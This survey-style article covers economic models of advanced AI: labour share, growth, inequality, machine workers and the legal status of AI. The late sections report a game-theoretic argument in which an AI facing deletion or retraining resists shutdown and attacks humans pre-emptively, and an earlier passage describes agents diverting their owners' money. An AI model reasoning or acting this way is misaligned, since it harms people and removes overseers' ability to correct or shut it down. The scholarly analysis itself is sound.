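# Economic models in which AI agents own, save and consume

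## How an economic model decides who is an agent, an owner and a consumer

Economists use models, which are small imaginary economies written as equations, to study how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would affect wages, prices and incomes. In most of these models, AI is a tool that people own and firms use for production, and everything it earns eventually goes to people. In a smaller group, AI systems have their own goals and, in some cases, a budget or property. Economists use this smaller group to study how much would be left for people to consume.

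The two groups of models often use nearly the same mathematics. They differ in who counts as an agent, who can own things, and whose use of resources counts as consumption. Economists usually make these decisions without comment, because for a long time there was only one sensible way to make them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observed that the profession had so far studied AI mostly as a tool in production.

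### Households, firms and prices

The main decision-maker in a standard model is the household. It has preferences, which rank the things it might consume (a family may prefer a warmer house to a second car). It also has a budget. A family with $50,000 in wages and $2,000 in interest can spend $52,000 this year without borrowing or selling anything. The family saves what it does not spend, and these savings add to its wealth. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 saved now becomes $1,050 next year.

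How much a household saves depends largely on its discount rate, which measures how much less it values consumption a year later. A patient household has a low discount rate. A common textbook version assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. In that version, a household that can earn 5 percent interest and has a discount rate of 2 percent consumes less early on so that its consumption can grow by about 3 percent a year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, it would keep its consumption constant.

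A firm in such a model has no wants. It hires labour, buys or rents capital (machines, buildings, software) and sells what it makes, and its profit belongs to the households that own it. The production function gives the output for each mix of inputs. For example, a bakery with two ovens and three bakers makes 600 loaves a day. Suppose the bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and power. If it pays the bakers $600 of that, the labour share is 60 percent. The other 40 percent is the capital share, which goes to whoever owns the ovens and the shop. For a whole country, the labour share is the part of national income that people receive as wages.

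Economists then look for a general equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market, given what each agent owns and wants. A better oven lowers the price of bread, which changes the demand for butter, bakers' pay and shop rents, and in equilibrium all of these have adjusted. Economists usually test whether the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. A nine-to-one split of ten loaves between two hungry people is Pareto efficient, because giving the second person more means taking bread from the first.

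Two "welfare theorems" connect markets to Pareto efficiency, and Hadfield and Koh take them as the natural benchmark for markets with AI agents. Under idealised conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome through markets if it first redistributes what the agents own.

Both welfare theorems concern only the agents in the model. If the modeller treats an AI system as an agent, moving a loaf's worth of resources from it to a hungry person makes an agent worse off, so Pareto efficiency gives no reason to do it. If the modeller treats the system as a machine, any resources it uses up without producing something in return are wasted.

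### How a machine enters the accounts

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, described how economists conventionally treat humans as agents and machines as objects. Humans supply labour and spending on them counts as consumption, while machines supply capital services and spending on them counts as investment. Economists describe human behaviour through preferences and machine behaviour as technology.

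Government statisticians draw the line in the same place. Their international rulebook is the System of National Accounts. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition, classes the electricity a business uses as "intermediate consumption", meaning a production cost that statisticians subtract from output. Ordinary repairs are classed the same way, while a renovation that raises capacity or substantially lengthens an asset's life counts as investment. A data centre's power bill and the replacement of a failed part are therefore costs, a new hall full of chips is investment, and neither is consumption in the sense in which a family consumes.

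On this basis, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) traced the AI boom in the US national accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Business purchases of computers and related equipment, which all count as investment, grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. The services that data centres sell count either as inputs to other industries or as final consumption by their users. AI may also be recorded separately, as Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* lists a new category for it under computer software in the classification of assets.

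The United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, another draft chapter, defines households as consisting of natural persons and consumption as satisfying "human wants or needs". Corporations produce and accumulate but, except for central banks, do no final consumption. An AI system with the legal power to own assets, take on debts and sign contracts might meet the chapter's test for a separate economic unit. But it would presumably be classed with corporations, and whatever it bought for itself would be recorded as a cost or an investment. Under these rules, people account for all final consumption by definition, either directly or through governments and other bodies that act for them. If AI agents began to take a growing share of what the economy produces, the official consumption figures would not show it.

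### Three switches

A modeller who wants to depart from this treatment has three separate switches to flip:

- Does the AI system have its own objective, which may differ from that of its owner or user?
- Does it keep the income it earns?
- Can it hold wealth from one year to the next?

In economics, an AI agent is an AI system that has its own objective and makes choices, whether or not it owns anything. Software companies use the phrase more loosely, for programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

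*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives the AI an objective but no income or property. In its model, people play a game with one another, and each may first consult an AI adviser. A person's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on the state of the world, minus the cost of the consultation. The adviser's payoff depends on the state of the world and on the conversation, but never directly on what happens afterwards. The person can veto any action, but the adviser's objective can still do harm. An adviser that is rewarded for seeming helpful in the moment has a reason to dwell on a product's surprising features, and the paper gives a numerical example in which a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that gives only accurate information.

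Hadfield and Koh argue that an AI system's objective can differ from its user's because a developer cannot specify everything the system should do, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. AI agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". How stable the preferences of present language models are is a disputed empirical question. People may also want the objectives to differ. In bargaining, it often helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than oneself, and people could choose an AI negotiator's preferences far more freely than a human's. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone did this, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

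An AI agent might also have income without building up wealth, for example if it has to spend its wage within the year on its own computing. Or it might hold assets that it has no wish to spend. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make someone answerable for what AI agents do. The law could tie each agent to a registered person or company, although few legal systems hold people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control. Or it could make the agent a legal person, as it does with corporations, so that others can sue it in its own name. That only works if the agent has assets for a court to seize, so a legislator who chose this route would be giving the agent wealth for reasons unrelated to what the AI system wants.

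*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) treats the AI as an agent, an owner and a consumer. In one example, two people and an AI agent buy services from each other, one unit of wealth at a time. The AI agent does best by buying from itself, for a reward of 1,000 at every step, so a unit that reaches it never comes back. In equilibrium, the two people therefore trade only with each other, even though the AI agent offers a better immediate reward. The related *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes equilibria in which the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the welfare of the less capable ones. These results depend heavily on the AI agent owning what it earns. If a human owner collected and spent its earnings, that wealth would return to circulation.

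*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026) treats language-model agents as firms and the company that coordinates them as the consumer. Because the AI agents produce but do not consume, the question of how much they leave for others to consume does not arise.

### Spending a person's money, and spending its own

Much of the recent work on AI agents in markets concerns software that handles money but owns none. Hadfield and Koh use the term "proxy consumer" for an AI agent that recommends purchases or makes them for a person. Because the agent doesn't know exactly what the person wants, it may buy the wrong bundle of goods, much as the person might by mistake. Prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move them and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero, but not if, for instance, most agents favour the same marketplace.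 Hadfield and Koh also point to one model in which skewed AI purchases lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for the agents' mistakes.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine whole markets of AI agents, which they call a sandbox economy. Its "permeability" is how much it and the human economy outside can affect each other. They expect a vast and highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless someone designs it otherwise. In practice, that would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

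A budget that an AI assistant manages for its user can easily look like the assistant's own. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it can later spend on something that matters more to its user. This assistant earns, saves and spends within the market, but on its user's behalf.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest granting every user the same amount of agent currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction with equal starting budgets as a standard of fairness, in which nobody should end up preferring another person's bundle to their own. To stop one person from collecting many allowances under invented names, the scheme could require proof that each account belongs to a different person. This proof would also keep the budgets delegated, since an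 AI system not acting for a person would get no allowance.

The two kinds of budget differ in who gets the money that the agent does not spend. Money left over from a delegated budget goes back to the user, whereas an AI agent with a self-owned budget keeps it and can lend it at interest to have more to spend the following year. The AI agent's own patience and wants affect who owns what only when the budget is self-owned. Tomašev and colleagues mention this possibility but do not develop it. They expect agents that operate independently of individual humans to outnumber personal assistants, and they describe proposals for software that would control physical assets such as energy grids.

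The line is less clear in practice than in a model. An AI agent that holds its owner's money commits diversion when it spends part of it on a goal the owner did not set. If nobody can stop the agent, it effectively has its own budget. The term "self-owned AI" therefore covers any AI system that keeps its earnings and can hold property, whether by law or only in fact.

### Three ways to model AI

Economists have combined these choices in three main ways. Some treat AI as owned capital, so everything it earns goes to its human owners, as with any other machine. Others treat AI agents as workers who supply labour for pay, and must then decide whether the agents keep that pay and can build up property from it. A third group treats AI agents as independent claimants on resources, as Korinek does in a framework that puts people and machines on the same footing. This approach starts from what each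 kind of entity "absorbs", Korinek's word for all the resources it uses up, whether these are called consumption, upkeep or investment.

### Shares and levels

Human consumption can be measured as an amount or as a share of total consumption, called the human consumption share. The amount is that share multiplied by total consumption, so the two can move in opposite directions.

People's consumption rises whenever total consumption grows by a larger factor than their share of it shrinks. Suppose an economy consumes $100 trillion of goods a year and people get 95 percent. Much later, the total is $10,000 trillion in constant prices and people get 5 percent. The total has grown by a factor of 100 and their share has shrunk by a factor of 19, so their consumption has risen from $95 trillion to $500 trillion. If the total had grown only tenfold, their consumption would have fallen by almost half,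 to $50 trillion. Dollar totals can also overstate how well off people are if land or food becomes much more expensive relative to everything else.

The labour share is a poor guide to either figure. Wages could fall from 60 percent of national income to 5 percent while people, as owners of the machines, still did all the consuming. The human wealth share, the part of all wealth that people own, can also mislead. If AI agents held 90 percent of wealth but reinvested all their income, they would consume nothing, and the human consumption share would be 100 percent.

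Some economists measure human consumption as a share of output rather than of total consumption. Suppose output is 100, of which people consume 30, AI agents consume 10, and 60 goes into new machines. People then account for 75 percent of consumption but 30 percent of output. Korinek would count the 60 as absorbed by machines, which makes 30 percent the relevant figure.

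## AI as capital that people own

Most economists who model advanced AI treat it as owned capital, with no income or wants of its own. In these models, everything firms produce goes to workers as wages or to the owners of capital as returns. If a country produces $100 trillion of goods a year and pays $60 trillion in wages, the owners of its machines, buildings and software get the other $40 trillion. If AI raised output tenfold and wages fell to zero, the owners would get all $1,000 trillion.

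The main attraction of this view is that, because people own the AI, people as a group gain from anything that makes the economy more productive. Which people gain is an open question. Modellers also don't have to guess what AI systems might want, and economists can use past data to estimate much of what the models do need, such as how readily firms replace workers with machines.

### How the labour share could fall towards zero

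Whether extra machines mostly benefit workers or owners depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, extra machines add little without extra people. A warehouse with more forklifts than drivers gains little from another forklift but would pay a lot for another driver, so extra capital raises wages by enough to increase the labour share. When the elasticity is above 1, extra machines remain useful without extra people, and the labour share falls as machines accumulate. The elasticity seems to have been below 1 so far. Knoblach and colleagues (2019) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not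 easily replace labour in the United States.

AI could change this. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the research on what happens if it does. Under almost any standard assumptions, growth speeds up dramatically and the labour share falls towards zero. In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output = A × K + B × L

Here K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine produces A in a year, and each worker produces B. Machines can produce more machines, so K can keep growing while L stays fixed. If A also improves, the growth rate rises, and the number of machines might double one year and triple the next.

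The table below shows results for three imaginary economies, calculated with the standard formula that Trammell and Korinek use. Each economy starts with a labour share of 60 percent. The number of machines then rises a hundredfold, and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
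| 2 | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | unchanged | 1.5% |

Wages rise most in the middle row, even though the labour share falls to 13 percent. Machines there can do most of what people do but still make people somewhat more productive. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, an extra machine doesn't make workers more productive, so wages stay the same while everything else grows. In the top row, the labour share rises to 99 percent only because the example leaves out technical progress. In reality, new technology has mostly made workers more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers and has kept the labour share roughly constant.

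Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the locals, wages end up unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the locals' total wages rise, although locals who do the same jobs as the immigrants may earn less.

They also describe an exception, in which machines can build other machines without people but need people to make consumer goods. Consumption then grows fast while the labour share stays constant, but they set this case aside because the result holds only if the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly 1.

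Trammell and Korinek doubt that a government could permanently steer technology away from replacing workers, because rising wages make replacement more profitable. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $1 million a year and a worker earns $60,000, so nobody buys the robot. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, and the robot never improves and its cost stays the same, a worker will cost more than the robot after about 140 years.

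### When wages fall as well

In the models described so far, the labour share falls but wages do not. Wages can fall too, for example if robots become so profitable that investors stop buying the equipment that makes workers productive, such as a builder's crane. Workers then produce less, which lowers their wages. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this, wages rise only if the technology that people work with improves fast enough to make up for the lost equipment.

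Workers fare worse when land and other natural resources are in fixed supply, because each additional machine or worker then has less to work with. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and all technical progress goes into robots, wages fall towards zero. Growth would still be fast, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If land earns 5 percent of income, full automation would raise capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and increase the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

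People may also prefer to get some services from other people, even if a machine could provide them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI systems. They point out that spending on horses has not approached zero since cars arrived. They conclude that economic theory cannot predict what such services would pay.

### Which people own the machines

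Once wages are a negligible part of income, income is distributed roughly as capital is. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel examine how this would affect inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages and lowered returns, but will be right once machines can replace people.

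They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, they put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund and wages became negligible, the figure for income would therefore rise to about 0.75.

Rich and poor Americans own different kinds of capital. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Company shares would probably gain much more value. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Private companies, in which most people cannot invest, hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

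Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach, say, 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more or earned more on their savings, inequality would keep growing. The gap between countries might also stop closing, because poor countries have caught up mainly by making better use of their workers.

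These claims are about shares, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wages could still be very high in absolute terms. Their main proposed remedy is a global progressive tax on capital.

In Trammell and Patel's essay, an AI system can act as an entrepreneur and still count as owned capital. Today, some founders of new companies become richer than the heirs of old fortunes, which slows the concentration of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this effect to end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Such an AI system would start companies, hire suppliers and compete with rivals, but its owner would keep the profit. They also describe an economy in which the state owns all capital, AI entrepreneurs use it to run competing firms, and people receive cash and decide what to consume.

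### Obstacles to a zero labour share

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, Albrecht (2026) accepts that the capital share might rise but sees no reason to expect it to reach 100 percent. If workers still add something of their own, the share can reach 100 percent only if capital accumulates forever. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation (the value that machines lose through wear and obsolescence) and pays them enough for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. But each new machine tends to lower the return on all of them.

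The economy in the middle row of the table shows how this can stop the fall in the labour share. Suppose machines at first earn 11.5 percent a year and lose 5 percent of their value each year, and savers require 4 percent a year to postpone consumption. Investors add machines until the return falls to 9 percent, which just covers the loss in value and the 4 percent savers require. There are then about two and a half times as many machines as at the start, and the labour share settles at 49 percent.

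If each machine becomes twice as productive at the same price, the return never falls below 9.2 percent, however many machines there are, so accumulation never stops and the labour share goes to zero. But if machines also become obsolete faster and lose 6 percent a year instead of 5, the required return is 10 percent and accumulation stops again. The outcome can therefore depend on small differences in productivity and durability.

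Albrecht argues that fast progress in AI raises depreciation, since each new generation of machines makes the last one less valuable. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate by Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 percent of their value a year. But they expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent a year, even after depreciation. If machines could build copies of themselves within a year or two, a 30 percent annual loss would not stop the stock of machines from growing.

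Albrecht is less convincing when he says that labour would be worthless if capital were a perfect substitute for it, regardless of how much capital exists. In Trammell and Korinek's equation, a worker still produces and earns B. The labour share goes to zero only because the number of machines keeps growing.

Another obstacle is that some tasks may be very hard to automate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output. Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If machines did nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities and people did the tenth at the same rate as before, output would rise only tenfold. People who do the remaining tasks can then be very well paid, and as Trammell and Patel acknowledge,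 the labour share might even rise.

Jones and Tonetti first applied this model to US history. They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so the economy gains whenever machines take over a task from people. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity in US private business would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

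They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These results are reasons to expect that people will still earn substantial wages for a long time, but they do not rule out a labour share near zero after that.

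### A model of the years to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a much shorter period, modeling the US economy up to 2030. The AI company Anthropic's research institute published it in September 2026. The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers.

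A user of the model chooses how many tasks AI can help with, how often firms use it for them, how much it lowers costs, how often it replaces the worker entirely, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of values:

- In the modest scenario, AI takes part in 4 percent of all work by 2030. It replaces the worker in half of these cases, and one new task appears for every two that AI takes over.
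- In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12 percent of all work and replaces the worker in three quarters of cases.
- In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30 percent of all work, which is about half of today's cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity where firms use it, replaces the worker in 90 percent of cases and creates no new tasks.

Korinek and colleagues do not present these as forecasts and attach no probabilities to them. The results for the start of 2030 are:

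| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total wages, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter and output rises by about a third, so total wages are almost the same as without AI. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Total wages in cognitive occupations are 31 percent lower than without AI, because both pay and employment fall. Other workers become relatively scarce, and their wages are 34 percent higher.

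Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) extends the same arithmetic to a longer period. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year for ten years, the economy would be more than twice as large as it would be without AI. The labour share could then fall from 60 to 28 percent before workers as a group were worse off than without AI.

The labour share falls in the scenario model, even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5, because AI takes over whole tasks. If a firm pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract and switches to an AI system that does it for $95, the wage bill falls by the full $100, but the firm saves only $5. Automating a task therefore harms workers most, relative to the gain in output, when it saves little.

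The result also depends on how quickly investors supply new capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what firms pay to rent it. When they lowered that growth to 1 percent in the extreme scenario, the average wage fell to 9 percent below its level without AI, and the return to capital after depreciation rose to 10.3 percent. When they let investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return of 6.5 percent, the average wage was 30 percent higher than without AI, and the labour share fell only to 49 percent. As long as people still do many of the tasks, fast accumulation of capital keeps its return down and helps workers.

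Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one on weak links, and both assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 in this paper and 2.5 percent by 2075 in the weak links paper, mainly because Jones and Tonetti derive the pace of automation from history, while this paper's scenarios assume it. The 15 percent also covers a single year in which firms hand over a great deal of work to AI at once. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

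### Why people do all the consuming

All of these models are built so that humans account for 100 percent of consumption, whatever numbers are used. Korinek and colleagues divide output into consumption, investment and research, and state that the returns to capital go to its owners. Trammell and Korinek model saving as an investor's choice between consuming now and later, and measure consumption per person. Neither model includes resources that an AI system uses for its own purposes.

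The owners of self-replicating machines might still reinvest most of what the economy produces rather than consume it. In the models, this is the owners' choice, since they could consume more at any time.

There is a good case for the assumption. AI systems today own nothing, and any money they handle belongs to a person or a company. Companies build these systems to serve customers, and a developer whose system kept part of its earnings would presumably treat this as a fault and fix it. Electricity and chips cost money, so owners also have a reason to limit what their machines use, and will switch a data centre to other work if they notice that what it is doing earns nothing. Leaving AI consumption out of a model that ends in 2030 is probably a small omission.

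It matters more over several generations, particularly if AI systems make the investment decisions. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the future into two stages for this reason. In the first, labour becomes less important but people remain the main consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Trammell and Patel's essay extends to the second stage but keeps the ownership rules of the first. Zvi's critique, *Dos Capital*, lists the essay's unstated assumptions, including that people stay in control of their investments and that others respect their property indefinitely.

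## AI agents as workers who are paid and may own property

Economists can also treat an AI system as a worker that adds to the supply of labour and earns the going wage. The equations barely change, since a machine that replaces a worker one for one can count as either capital or labour. But the modeller has to specify who receives the machine's wage, such as an owner, a lender or the machine itself.

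### Hanson's model of machine workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model. With the values Hanson used for the main example, output depends on four things:

output = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the number of people plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them, so computers enter the model both as workers and as tools that make workers more productive. Doubling labour raises output by 19 percent, and doubling the number of ordinary computers raises it by 1.4 percent.

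At first, machine workers cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. As ordinary computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and wages rise in line with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, a machine worker pays for itself, and investors build as many as they can profitably employ.

Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, and that the price of computers halves every two years. Before machine workers appear, output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because labour is no longer limited by population growth and can expand as fast as investors can pay for it. Falling computer prices also raise growth far more once they lower the cost of labour.

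If only people can provide some services, and this work keeps a fifth of labour's original weight in production, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages keep rising with output. Hanson got similar results in a version where machines take over one type of job after another. In that version, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if computer prices kept halving every two years, output per person grew by 22 percent a year, and people's advantage over machines were three times as large in a job that is hard to automate as in an easy one.

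Hanson called these estimates conservative, because technology in the main model improves no faster when the economy grows faster. But the model also assumes that machines never wear out and that firms can build them instantly, which makes the estimates less conservative. So does the assumption that jobs are easier to substitute for one another than in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, because the jobs that machines can't yet do then hold back growth less. Hanson cited an extrapolation of past growth in which the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, but this had not happened by late 2026.

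### Who gets the machine's wage

In Hanson's model, people and machine workers are interchangeable and earn the same wage. That wage must cover both the return investors require and the machine's loss in value as newer ones get cheaper. Suppose investors require 45 percent a year, which is plausible in an economy growing that fast, and the price of a machine worker falls at a rate of 35 percent a year. The machine must then earn 80 percent of its price each year. If people earn $60,000, investors start building machine workers when the price reaches $75,000. Two years later the price is $37,500 and the wage is $30,000, and wages could fall below what a person needs to live on.

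Consumption per intelligence, meaning total consumption divided by the number of people and machine workers, falls just as fast. Output grows by 45 percent a year, but the number of workers doubles about every ten months. This average is a poor guide to how people live. If people own a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers owe, their income grows as fast as output, so they could become rich even as their wages fall towards zero.

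Hanson required only that whoever pays for a machine gets the money back. An investor might own the machine and take its wage, or lend money to an "autonomous" machine that repays the debt from its earnings. Competition makes the two arrangements equivalent. In the example, the wages that a $75,000 machine will earn over its lifetime, discounted at 45 percent a year, are worth exactly $75,000, so a machine that borrowed its purchase price would owe its lender everything it ever earned.

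The result changes if the AI systems keep their wages free of debt. Labour receives a quarter of output in Hanson's example, and almost all of that share would then go to AI systems. People would still receive the income from other capital as long as they kept it, but AI systems could use their savings to buy some of that capital too. Investors would stop paying for new AI workers because they could no longer collect the wages. AI systems would have to finance new workers from their own savings, so growth would depend on how much they chose to save.

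*On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy* (Bergstrom, 1971) applies the standard proof that market-clearing prices exist to an economy with slavery. Both this proof and the theorem that competitive markets are Pareto efficient need someone to own each hour of labour, but the owner does not have to be the worker. Freeing a slave without compensating the slaveholder makes the slaveholder worse off, so an economy with slavery can be Pareto efficient even when the slaves count as agents. An economy where AI workers are owned and one where they are freed can therefore both be Pareto efficient, so we can't tell from efficiency alone which is better.

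Bergstrom started from a calculation by Conrad and Meyer, who found that just before the American Civil War, a slave sold for roughly the discounted value of the slave's future work. They took this as evidence that economic forces alone were unlikely to end slavery. Prices in Hanson's model work the same way, so an AI system that wanted to buy its freedom would have to offer its owner all its future earnings, unless it would earn more once free.

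Ownership may also change how much work gets done. Barzel, in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, observed that free people choose how much to work and how much to consume as a single decision, which makes labour unlike any other input. Slaves do not make this joint choice. Hanson's machine workers don't either, because his model gives them no preferences. They work as long and as hard as the technology allows, regardless of who receives the wage.

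### What the law allows in 2026

Under present law, AI systems are property, like other software. According to Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an AI system therefore cannot make an enforceable contract, so its trading partner can refuse to pay. If the partner does pay, the system's owner can take the money. The owner can also promise the system a share of its earnings and then break the promise, or delete the system. The system has no legal duties either, so nobody can sue it.

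Some US states have already ruled out personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising it.

Salib and Goldstein use companies as a precedent because companies are legal persons that can own property, make contracts and sue. An AI system could in practice make all of a company's decisions. But it could not own the shares, and in Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, every director must be human. Similarly, a trust's assets could pay for an AI system's computing, but the trustee holds the legal title and so must be a person or a company.

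These arrangements could still give an AI system a budget in practice if the people involved always followed its recommendations. But those people could stop at any time, and the AI system would have no claim in court.

### A game in which both sides do best by striking first

Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Their main argument is about human safety. They consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around what people will do, and are "moderately" powerful. People can't reliably control such a system, but it can't be sure of defeating them.

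A company that owns such a system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, because any computing time the system spends on its own goals is a loss to the company. A system that expects this has reason to resist. Since other people and governments would probably help the company, the system also has reason to disable them first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between people and AI. The payoffs have no units, and only their relative sizes matter.

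| | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with contract rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per trade, for as long as they trade |

Under present law, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks too. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI system that already expects people to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose.

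A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. People could still make the AI system work for them, but the right would shift part of the gains to the system. In their example, people get 3,500 and the AI system gets 1,500 of a total of 5,000. This split is stable because the system gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and people get more than the 3,000 they would have if they left the system alone. If the total were only 3,999, no split would satisfy both conditions. The AI system might also doubt that people would respect a right that required them to give something up every day.

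Trade makes both sides better off, so each has a reason to continue. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, such a deal is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. A side that takes the goods without paying gets a payoff of 5, and one that pays and receives nothing gets 0, so the deal never happens and each side is left with 1. If courts enforce contracts, a cheat gets only 2, while honest trade gives each side 3. Courts can enforce payment for a vaccine, but a contract not to attack would be useless because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

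Each side earns 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than 5,000, which is more than it could gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then prefer peace.

That conclusion depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each side values each trade 0.06 percent less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 5,000, however long they continue. If the sides trade every day, peace requires a discount rate below about 20 percent a year. If they trade once a year, it requires almost perfect patience, unless the gains from each trade grow.

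The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, regardless of what it earned before. A real attacker would keep its earlier gains, so its decision to attack would depend on how much it still expected to gain from trade. An AI system that expected people to have little left to sell would have little reason to delay an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights would fail to protect people in that case, and that peace requires a game with no known last round.

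Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein call this a "stag hunt", after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. They argue that rational players would choose peace because it would leave them so much better off. With their payoffs, if peace will last for 1,667 trades, a player should hold back only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other side will too. That threshold falls to 50 percent at 2,000 trades and 9 percent at 5,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AI systems rights early, while people could still control them, because making that sacrifice would show that people meant to keep the peace.

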